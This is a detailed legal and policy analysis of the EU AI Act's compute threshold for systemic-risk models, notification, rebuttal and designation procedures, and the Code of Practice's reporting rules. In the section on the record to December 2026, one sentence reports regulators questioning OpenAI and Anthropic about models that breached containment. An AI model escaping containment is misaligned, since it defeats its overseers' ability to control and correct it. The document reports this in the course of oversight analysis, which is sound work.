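Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that the French and German governments wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. One such firm is the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large 2 model Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold, so the call for revision did not come only from those who wanted lighter rules.

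Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the Spanish presidency's draft of November 2023, is the obvious revision, but new evidence makes it look risky. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training), according to a clarification reported by the forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Most of a leading developer's models from this year would therefore fall below a 10²⁶ threshold and escape the presumption and the notification that goes with it.

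In many cases these models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, but Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so the disclosure doesn't show whether they also fell below 10²⁵. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which casts some doubt on the Claude entries in Epoch AI's list. The estimate for Claude 3 Opus is only 1.6 × 10²⁵, so a twofold overestimate would mean the model was under the threshold.

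Better algorithms explain how a frontier model can use so little compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held for three years, developers would need 216 times less compute for the same capability. A model equivalent to one that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would now take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the Commission's rule of thumb for counting as a general-purpose model. This extrapolation is crude, since efficiency gains vary with the task and the size of the model, but it shows why a fixed compute threshold cannot represent the same level of danger over time.

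Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should follow the compute that frontier developers use, which has generally risen, if the class is meant to contain only frontier models, but it should fall as algorithms improve if the class is meant to contain every model above a certain level of danger. The Act's wording fits the first purpose better, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and requires thresholds that "reflect the state of the art". On that reading, an old or mediocre model above 10²⁵ FLOP does not belong in the class, however dangerous its capabilities would have seemed in 2023.

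The present rule allows two corrections, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate other models. The right to contest is more reliable, because a provider knows when its model is mediocre and has a reason to say so, whereas the Commission has to find an efficient and dangerous model without a notification. Benchmarks could supplement compute even before training, since developers can forecast scores from smaller runs, and the guidelines invite such forecasts from providers that contest their classification. But a forecast of a model's capabilities is easier to dispute than a booking of 20,000 chips.

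The 10²⁵ threshold is therefore still reasonable as an early warning. A low threshold creates little work for providers, because the notification itself requires only a number and an explanation. The burden comes from the duties that follow classification as a systemic-risk model. Using a low compute threshold for notification and a capability test for the heavier duties would address much of the criticism from both sides. However, the Act uses the same condition for both, so separating them would probably require new legislation.

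In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. One deals with compute thresholds, and others propose ways to identify high-impact capabilities and to use a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. This work could support additional benchmarks under Article 51(3), which says that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to update the thresholds when necessary. The Commission decides when an update is necessary.

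No delegated act appears to have changed the threshold so far. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus, still sets it at 10²⁵. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

### No reply to wait for

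Article 52 does not make training or release depend on the Commission's response, so a provider may start a training run the day after it notifies. The article does not require the Commission to acknowledge a notification and sets no deadline for an answer. It has no waiting period like the one for real-world testing, and it lacks the words "prior to placing", which make appointing a representative a condition of release.

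The Commission has not tried to create a waiting period through its guidelines either. The guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training, with the stated aims of easing compliance and ensuring "timely market placement". In its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission promised to work closely with providers in the first year, especially those that follow the Code, so that models could reach the EU market "without delay".

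The stricter duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition, whether or not the AI Office has read or answered the notification. If a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP in the third week of training, its provider must already be assessing the model's risks.

A provider that misses the deadline breaks the law, and the Commission may designate the model and impose a fine. But late notification does not make the release itself unlawful. The developer of the 1.02 × 10²⁵ model could in principle finish its three-day run on 100,000 chips and put the model online before its two weeks expired. The Commission could object that the developer had not notified it "without delay", but Article 52 would give the Commission no ground to treat the release as premature.

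## Rebuttal, designation and the public list of systemic-risk models

Passing the compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic-risk status, so a provider can dispute that status when it notifies the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk on its own initiative. Article 52 governs both procedures.

### The case a provider has to make

Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model meets the condition may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". A general complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger would therefore fail, since it isn't about the provider's model. The provider must submit its arguments with the notification, so it has at most two weeks to write them unless it starts early.

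Read literally, this provision covers models that have high-impact capabilities, because Article 51(1)(a) sets that condition. The provider would have to concede that its model is among the most capable and then show that it poses no systemic risks. In its guidelines, the European Commission also accepts the simpler argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute. Systemic risks are by definition specific to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose such risks. This reading makes rebuttal useful to developers of large models with mediocre capabilities.

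The provider must supply the evidence. This should include what the provider knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities, such as benchmark results or, before training, forecasts from smaller runs. The Commission "strongly" advises providers to add anything else that affects capabilities, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the training techniques, the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once.

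The Commission then asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word is not in Article 52 and seems to make rebuttal harder. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the developer of a model trained with 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a better chance than the developer of a model with the same scores trained with 6.2 × 10²⁵. Because the standard rises as the most advanced models improve, a developer whose model only matches the best of 2024 should have a good case in late 2026.

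A provider that concedes its model has high-impact capabilities has far fewer arguments for keeping it out of the systemic-risk class. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to leave a model out. If a filter stops a model from helping with biological weapons, the Commission treats the filter as part of the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires. The guidelines contain no example of an argument that would succeed. A developer that left biology and computer security out of the training data might argue that its model should be excluded for that reason, though the Commission could regard that choice as another safeguard.

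### While the Commission considers the case

Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they are insufficient, but sets no deadline for doing so. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, has a very similar rebuttal clause and gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a company once it has complete information. Under the AI Act, a provider can rely only on the general right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to have its affairs handled within a reasonable time. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its views and give it access to the file.

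The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, however strong they are. If the Commission rejects them, the provider has owed those duties since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision, and acceptance does not excuse an earlier breach.

This gives providers a reason to argue early. In the earlier example, the company with 20,000 chips notifies the Commission by 15 February and passes the threshold on 15 March. If the Commission accepts its arguments within those four weeks, the stricter duties never begin. If the Commission doesn't answer until October, the company has months of compliance work, but it can still release the model in September as planned.

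After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, for example because further training makes the model much more capable than forecast, or if the provider finds that the information it submitted was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also later designate the model on other grounds.

### Two kinds of designation

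The last sentence of Article 52(1) allows the European Commission to designate a model "of which it has not been notified". The Commission's guidelines apply this to providers that should have notified and did not, and such providers also risk a fine. Article 52(4) also lets the Commission designate a model whose provider never had to notify, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

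The routes into the class differ in when the duties start and in how a provider can get out again.

| Route into the class | Stricter duties apply from | Later exit under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Notification, with no rebuttal or a rejected one | The moment the model met the condition | None |
| Designation after a missed notification, Article 52(1) | The moment the model met the condition | None |
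| Designation under Article 52(4) | The day the provider learns of the decision | Request for reassessment after six months |

The Commission may designate a model as presenting systemic risk under Article 52(4), on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In both cases it has to apply the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

| Point | What the Commission considers | Weakness as evidence |
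|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | A new, small model can outperform an old, large one |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Developers publish little about quality |
| (c) | Training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training | Efficient methods lower the figure without lowering capability |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Shows what kind of model it is, but not how good it is |
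| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use | Results depend on the choice of tests |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access | Available only after release |
| (g) | Number of registered end users | Misses people who run downloaded copies |

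The Commission should base its decision on "an overall assessment" of the criteria, according to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. A model therefore does not have to meet all seven criteria. Reaching 10,000 business users also does not automatically make it a systemic-risk model, because the presumption in point (f) covers only its reach.

It is unclear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", so a widely used model with modest capabilities might qualify on impact. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider could argue that its model poses none. A designation would be easier to defend if the Commission had evidence of both capabilities and impact. The Commission can also amend Annex XIII by delegated act.

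### The scientific panel's qualified alert

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Providers' duties had already applied for ten months by then, and nobody could have issued an alert during that time.

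According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must name a contact point at the provider and set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

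The cross-reference in Article 52(4) covers only alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets the Article 51 conditions is the more obvious reason to classify it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* shows that lawmakers wanted the panel to point out models "that should possibly be classified" as posing systemic risk. The mismatch probably matters little, because the Commission can act on its own initiative after either kind of alert.

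An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers after informing the board of national representatives, but it does not change a model's status or oblige the Commission to act. The panel is useful because its members can raise a concern about a model that the AI Office has missed or would prefer not to pursue. If a third of the members agree, they can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office can refuse.

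### A distilled model below the threshold

Designation matters most for a model that is as good as the best but needed little compute. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 95 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Some of that text comes from a larger parent model, whose answers the new model learns to imitate. The training itself takes

6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The parent model has 300 billion parameters and generates 500 billion tokens of private text for the purpose. At two operations per parameter per token, this adds 3 × 10²³ FLOP and brings the total to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total excludes the compute used to train the parent, which may have been 10²⁶ FLOP.

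The total is 60% of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Even if the company has underestimated the figure by 30%, the total is still below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. The rule on modified models does not apply either, because the company started with fresh parameters. If it had started from the parent's parameters, the parent's training compute would have counted and put the total far above the threshold.

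Now suppose the model matches the most advanced models on benchmarks, which is the comparison the law requires. It then has high-impact capabilities, so it belongs to the systemic-risk class under Article 51(1)(a) without a Commission decision. Matching several notified models would not be enough, because some of them may be old or mediocre. The company has to assess and mitigate the risks, but under the guidelines it does not have to notify the Commission, since neither of the two current triggers applies.

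The answer is less clear if the company also developed the parent, because a provider's further work on a model counts as part of the same model. The European Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small model derived from the company's own notified parent might therefore count as a version of that parent, and so already be classed as a systemic-risk model. However, the model in this example has its own pre-training run on 10 trillion tokens, which is a good reason to treat it as new.

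The AI Office would probably first hear of the model after its release, from published scores or from the panel. It could then ask the company for its compute figures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office first used this power on 24 August 2026. The company's answer would show that it had not broken the duty to notify. The last sentence of Article 52(1) might still cover the model, since it refers to any model the Commission has not been told about. But the guidelines reserve that route for breaches, so the Commission would be expected to use Article 52(4).

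Under Annex XIII, the model's parameters and compute would count against designation, and its benchmark results would count in favour. The company could reply that the scores overstate the model's ability, because a distilled model learns to copy its parent's answers to familiar questions and does worse on new ones. This objection is reasonable, and the Commission could test it by evaluating the model on non-public tasks. If the model also did well on those, low compute would be a weak defence, because Article 52(4) is meant for models that the compute threshold misses.

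From the day the company learned of the designation, it would have to comply with the rules for providers of systemic-risk models. Europeans might have been using the model for months by then. The Commission could in theory designate a model before release, but without a notification it would have to find out about it some other way.

### Reassessment after six months

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation under Article 52(4) once six months have passed since the decision. If the Commission designated the distilled model on 1 March 2027, the company could file a request from 1 September. If the Commission reassessed the model and confirmed the designation on 1 December, the company could file another request from 1 June 2028.

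Each request for reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. For example, better models may have surpassed the designated one, or most of its users may have switched to a competitor. An argument that the Commission was wrong from the start is not new, so the company would have to take it to the EU's General Court within two months of the decision. The Commission must take a request into account, but it can decline to reassess the model, and Article 52(5) sets no deadline for its answer.

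Providers that entered the class through notification do not have this right, which is odd because their models also become outdated. A provider could argue that a model leaves the class once it no longer matches the most advanced models. However, Article 52 has no procedure for confirming this, and under the guidelines a rebuttal is assessed against the state of the art at the time of notification, so a cautious provider would keep complying.

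### The record to December 2026

No designation or qualified alert appears to be public as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, is the nearest thing to a record of the panel's work. The panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, and it was still settling the scope of its first work on evaluations and on particular risks. The article does not mention an alert, and the Commission would probably have reported one, since it reported the questions.

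It is unknown whether any provider has filed a rebuttal. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals, so the Commission could have accepted or rejected several without outsiders knowing. The AI Office may also settle disputes about a model's status informally. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

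Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet, sixteen months after the duties began to apply. The article sets no date for the first list, so it is hard to call the Commission legally late. The article also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. That is a good reason to leave out a model that a company has notified but not announced, but not a model that is already on sale.

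A model's legal status does not depend on the list, but outsiders need it to check how the rules work. For its August 2026 survey of training-data summaries, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Dublin research group AIAL had to use the size of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and GPT 5.6 Sol, and their position at the frontier, to infer that they pose systemic risk. With a list, the group could have looked the models up, and researchers could have asked why a comparable model was missing.

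### Open-weight and Chinese models as the likely test

The first contested designation may well involve a Chinese open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Some of these models are highly capable but needed little compute to train. DeepSeek reported that its December 2024 model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a third of the threshold. More recently, AIAL cited press reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is comparable to larger American models.

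There is also some reason to doubt that Chinese developers will notify without being prompted. The Act requires every provider to publish a training-data summary, but AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models. A company that ignores this duty may also be careless about notification, but the evidence is weak because notifications are confidential and AIAL also found Western companies' summaries very hard to locate.

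The Commission would first have to establish which route applies. If a model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider should have notified and may face a fine. If it used less, the Commission can only use Article 52(4). Outside estimates are too rough to settle this for a model near the threshold, since a model estimated at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily have used 1.3 × 10²⁵. The Commission would need the developer's own figures, and a developer with no office in Europe might not answer.

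An open model's reach is also hard to measure, because people who download it do not register with its developer and other companies can host copies for their own customers. A widely used open model could therefore appear almost unused under the criteria based on registered users. The Commission would have to rely mostly on evaluations, which it can run on an open model without the developer's help.

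The lighter treatment of open-source providers also frees them from appointing a representative in the EU, as the European Commission explains. Designation would end that treatment. A Chinese open-source developer would then have to appoint a representative after its model was already on the market, whereas other foreign providers must do so before release.

Designation would do little about copies that people had already downloaded. It would have more effect on later versions from the same pre-training run, which count as the same model. If the developer started a new run below the threshold, the Commission would have to designate the resulting model separately.

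## September 2024 to July 2025: the Code of Practice and the Model Report

A notification under Article 52 contains little beyond how much compute a model will use, unless the provider contests the model's classification. The Act left the Code of Practice to specify how providers of systemic-risk models could show that they assess and mitigate the risks. The Code therefore had to establish what safety information providers would give the AI Office about a new model, and whether they would provide it before the release.

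The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Work began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Three of the groups, led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, dealt with systemic risk. Companies that develop models also had their own workshops, including one on 23 October.

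### What changed from draft to draft

The first draft, dated 14 November 2024 and released by the European Commission, was stricter than the Act on timing. A signatory would estimate its compute before starting a training run and notify the AI Office if the model would fall into the systemic-risk class. Under Article 52 alone, a provider may start training first and notify a few days later. The draft set no notice period, although The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* described a duty to notify two weeks before training starts. The two weeks appear only in Article 52(1), which the drafters quoted just above the measure and which gives providers two weeks *after* they know that a model will qualify.

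The draft also required signatories to send the safety report "ahead of the decisions" it concerned, in particular before releasing a new model. The report had to be the same document that the company used internally to make those decisions. Signatories also had to explain in their Frameworks when a release would need authorisation from outsiders, such as the AI Office, though the draft itself did not oblige anyone to seek it.

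The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open for comment until mid-January 2025, includes boxes in which the chairs explain what they changed and often at whose request. Providers worried that sending a Model Report before release might suggest that they needed approval, so the chairs made the report due at release and only encouraged signatories to send it two weeks earlier. The chairs also stated that signatories did not need outside authorisation and only had to disclose whether outsiders had a say.

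Some respondents also objected to giving the AI Office the same report that managers had used. They argued that legal departments would then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs dropped the requirement. The objection is plausible, since people write more cautiously when a regulator will read their work. The drawback is that the AI Office now receives a document written for it and cannot assume that the company's managers based their decisions on the same text.

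The chairs kept the compute estimate before training but gave signatories two weeks to notify if the estimate exceeded the threshold. Some feared that this would create an additional duty to estimate compute. The chairs replied that companies were unlikely to start such expensive runs without a reasonable estimate. The Commission later used the same argument in its guidelines.

Participants disagreed most clearly over external testing before release. Providers said there were too few established evaluators and feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", while other participants wanted mandatory testing. Under the compromise, a signatory could skip outside assessors if it had the expertise itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. It could also skip them if it had looked in good faith and found nobody qualified. The chairs stressed that providers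 could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

The second draft was stricter in other respects. It set a deadline of five business days for giving the AI Office an updated Framework; the first draft had none. It also proposed dozens of numerical performance indicators, such as having 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk level meet the state of the art.

These indicators disappeared in March 2025 with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in which the chairs explained that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The draft still contained 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed several improvements but called some provisions "overly complex" and said others went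 beyond the Act.

The Act called for a final Code by 2 May 2025, but the final version is dated 10 July on the unofficial reading site *Code of Practice* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, reduced the 16 commitments to ten.

| What the AI Office receives | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
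| Notice of a large training run | Before the run starts | Within two weeks of an estimate above the threshold | No separate rule, so Article 52(1) applies |
| Framework | Latest version, no deadline | Within five business days of a confirmed update | Within five business days of confirmation, with new deadlines for confirming it |
| Model Report | Before the decision it concerns, in particular before release | By release, ideally two weeks earlier | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
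| Technical documentation listed in the Act | On request | Inside the Model Report | On request |

The final text no longer even encourages signatories to send the Model Report two weeks early. A company that received critical questions from its regulator a week before launch would have found it awkward to go ahead, even though an early deadline would not have made the regulator's approval a legal requirement. The providers' concern therefore had some basis, but the same pressure was a good reason to keep the early deadline, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

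A two-week lead would have helped only if the AI Office had enough people to read the reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chairs' statement on the final text, in which they called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also said they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers.

### The Framework and its deadlines

The Framework is a signatory's standing document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. Measure 1.1 requires it to describe how the company will test models during development, which levels of risk the company distinguishes, which safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. This gives the AI Office some of the forward-looking safety information that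 a notification lacks.

Two deadlines apply to the Framework. The signatory must have confirmed it:

- no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission under Article 52(1), and
- no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market.

"Confirmed" means that the document has received the approvals required by the applicable governance procedures, which in practice are the company's own. The AI Office does not have to approve it. Under Measure 1.4, the signatory then gives the Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days, and the same deadline applies to every confirmed update.

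To comply with the Code's second deadline, a signatory without a Framework must wait at least two weeks after confirming one before releasing a systemic-risk model. The AI Office should then have the Framework at least about a week before the release. The waiting period ends even if the Office has not read it.

But this waiting period will rarely matter for an established developer. One Framework covers all of a signatory's models, and the Code does not expressly require the company to confirm it again for each release. The two-week rule also does not mention updates, so if a company changes its Framework the day before a launch, the AI Office may receive the new version only after the model is available.

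Signatories must review the Framework every 12 months after a model's release, or sooner if they have reason to think that it no longer works or that they are not following it. The second draft required these reviews at least every six months.

### The acceptance rule

Commitment 4 specifies how much risk signatories must mitigate before releasing a model, which Article 55 does not. They may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, so the rule can also apply to models that a company keeps for itself. Measure 1.2 also requires them to complete a full risk assessment before release.

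Each signatory sets its own criteria and has to justify them in its Framework. For every systemic risk it identifies, it normally defines tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the scale doesn't run out. A company may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, except for four risks that every signatory has to assess:

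- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must judge each risk separately and also the overall risk. It must include a safety margin in case the true risk is higher than the assessment suggests. The margin must account for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the test, that the testers failed to bring out its full abilities, and that users get around the safeguards.

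Suppose that a company tests its model on 100 laboratory problems that someone would have to solve to make a biological weapon. It decides that a model reaches the next tier at 60 correct answers, but sets a margin of 15 points because better tools might raise the score later. A model that solves 50 problems then counts as having reached the tier. The company may release it only if it has safeguards that make the risk acceptable at that level. Without the margin, it could have treated the model as belonging to the tier below. (The Code prescribes neither the test nor these numbers.)

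If the company finds a risk unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, it must reduce the risk before continuing. As necessary, it must hold back the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it if it is already on the market. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the beginning. The first draft would have let a company that failed its own conditions use a cost-benefit analysis to justify going ahead. The final text is stricter on this point because it has no such exception.

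The weakness is that the company both defines the risk tiers and judges whether its own model meets them. The second draft had asked for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" across signatories where possible, in line with any AI Office guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues left that wording out of the final version, so two companies can reach different decisions about equally dangerous models while both follow their own Frameworks. A company whose model is about to fail could also revise its tiers. It would have to record how and why in a changelog and send the update to the AI Office, and a change made only to let one model through would be hard to defend as state of the art.

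Self-set criteria still constrain a company, because it has to commit to them in writing and an outsider can later compare its decision with them. The chairs would also have found it difficult to set common limits in 2025, when developers used different tests and had little evidence on how test scores relate to real harm. But even a rough common minimum for the four specified risks would have made the rule much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

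### What the Model Report contains

The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model and explains the release decision to the AI Office. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 specify its contents.

Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to describe the model's architecture, training method and data, capabilities and typical behaviour, and how it differs from the signatory's other models. The signatory must also explain how it expects people to use the model, including to develop, oversee or test other models, and how the available versions differ. The report must also specify how the signatory intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, which of them take priority, and what it should refuse to do. This specification includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

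Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. For example, a signatory might write that its conclusion depends on users being unable to fine-tune the model. It would then have to revisit that conclusion if it later offered fine-tuning. The signatory must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether governments or outside evaluators influenced the decision.

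Measure 7.3 sets out the supporting evidence the signatory must provide. The signatory must report how it identified and estimated the risks, and compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is at full capability. It must also provide all relevant evaluation results and explain the tasks, the scoring and the methods it used to draw out the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples may show, for instance, that a model scored badly on a dangerous task because it refused to answer, not because it lacked the ability.

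The same measure requires the company to describe its safeguards, including their limitations and the attackers its security should be able to withstand. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ.

Under Measure 7.4, signatories also include in the Model Report any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, who keep control over the publication of their findings. By default, independent evaluators must test the model alongside the company's own staff. A signatory can do without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, or if it could not find anyone qualified despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. Either way, it must explain this in the report. After a failed search, it must also allow for the additional uncertainty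 when it assesses the risks, a condition that the second draft did not contain.

Measure 7.5 covers developments that matter beyond a single model, such as a design that makes training much more efficient, a technique for training across many distributed sites, or signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. A signatory that discovers a more efficient training method would have to tell the AI Office if the method materially changes the risks. Such reports could help the Commission find efficient models that the compute threshold misses.

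### When the AI Office must have the report

Signatories commit to creating the Model Report before they place the model on the market. Under Measure 7.7, they must give the AI Office access to it "by the time" the model goes on the market, so a company that uploads the report minutes before launch meets the deadline. The version they submit must be complete, apart from redactions required by national security laws that apply to the company.

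A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report "without delay". The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any changes in the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). The Code does not specify how or when the Office should decide whether a signatory is acting in good faith.

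The interim report can leave out the evaluation results, the samples and the outside reports. The AI Office may therefore know why a company thinks its model is safe but have to wait up to three weeks to check the evidence. This delay matters most for open-weight models.

Signatories must finish the risk assessment before release even if they use the extension. The extension literally covers only "providing" the report, not writing it, but the drafters probably meant to allow time for completing the text, since a company with a finished report would hardly need three weeks to send it.

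The Code sets no deadline for the AI Office to read a report and specifies no consequence if the Office does not respond. If the Office finds a report's reasoning weak, it has to rely on its powers under the Act.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model or the publication of better tests. It should do so within a reasonable time. If the signatory's own change to the model, such as further training, triggers the update, it must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available. The AI Office then receives the update within five business days after it is confirmed, which may be after the new version has gone online.

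For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

The first draft would have required signatories to publish their Frameworks and reports, with redactions. Providers objected that this was burdensome and went beyond the Act. Under the final text, signatories must publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

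### Similar models and small firms

The category of "similarly safe or safer models" spares signatories from repeating work on a model that adds little risk. The signatory compares its model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The reference model must either have reached the market before the chapter was published, or have passed a full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The signatory also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it automatically has for its own models but seldom has for a competitor's closed model.

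The new model qualifies if it meets three tests:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than those of the reference model, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

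A company needs no independent evaluators before releasing a qualifying model, and does not have to give outside researchers the usual free access for testing afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can skip the six-monthly updates. It also need not publish a summary of its Model Report. It still has to write the report and deliver it on time, explaining why the model qualifies. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped.

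Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment. This is convenient, but it treats a lack of known problems as evidence of safety. The allowance for minor gains also carries some risk, because a company could compare each new model with the previous one and let small increases add up. Each reference model from after that date must pass the full assessment, which limits this drift. But because of the exemption, outsiders may not have tested any of the later models.

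Small and medium-sized enterprises, and somewhat larger firms that the Code calls small mid-caps, may include less detail in the Model Report to the extent that their size and capacity require it. They can also ask the AI Office for help with evaluations and monitoring. They get no extra time under Measure 7.7, and the acceptance rule applies to them in full.

### A calendar for one imaginary model

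The company in the earlier example settles its training plan on 1 February 2027, trains the model from 1 March to 30 May and releases it on 1 September. The company is American, has signed the Code and does not yet have a Framework. The last column uses the categories from the first section.

| Date | What happens | Source | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Last day to notify the Commission | Article 52(1) | Reporting duty |
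| 15 March | Last day to confirm the Framework, if the company notified on 15 February | Measure 1.1 | Prior step |
| 22 March | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework, if the company confirmed it on 15 March | Measure 1.4 | Reporting duty |
| 1–28 July | Staff and outside evaluators test the model for 20 business days | Measure 3.2 | Prior step |
| 18 August | Last day on which confirming a Framework would still allow release on 1 September | Measure 1.1 | Waiting period |
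| 20 August | The company finds the risks acceptable | Commitment 4 | Prior step |
| 31 August | The company finishes the Model Report | Commitment 7 | Prior step |
| 31 August | The company has appointed a representative in the EU | Article 54 | Prior step |
| **1 September** | **Release; the AI Office has the full or interim Model Report** | Measure 7.7 | Reporting duty |
| 22 September | Last day for the full report, if the company sent an interim one | Measure 7.7 | Reporting duty |
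| 1 March 2028 | Updated report, if the model is still among the company's most capable | Measure 7.6 | Reporting duty |

The Code fixes the order of the tests, the risk decision and the completion of the report, but the company chooses the dates. The Code gives twenty business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations and does not set it as a minimum.

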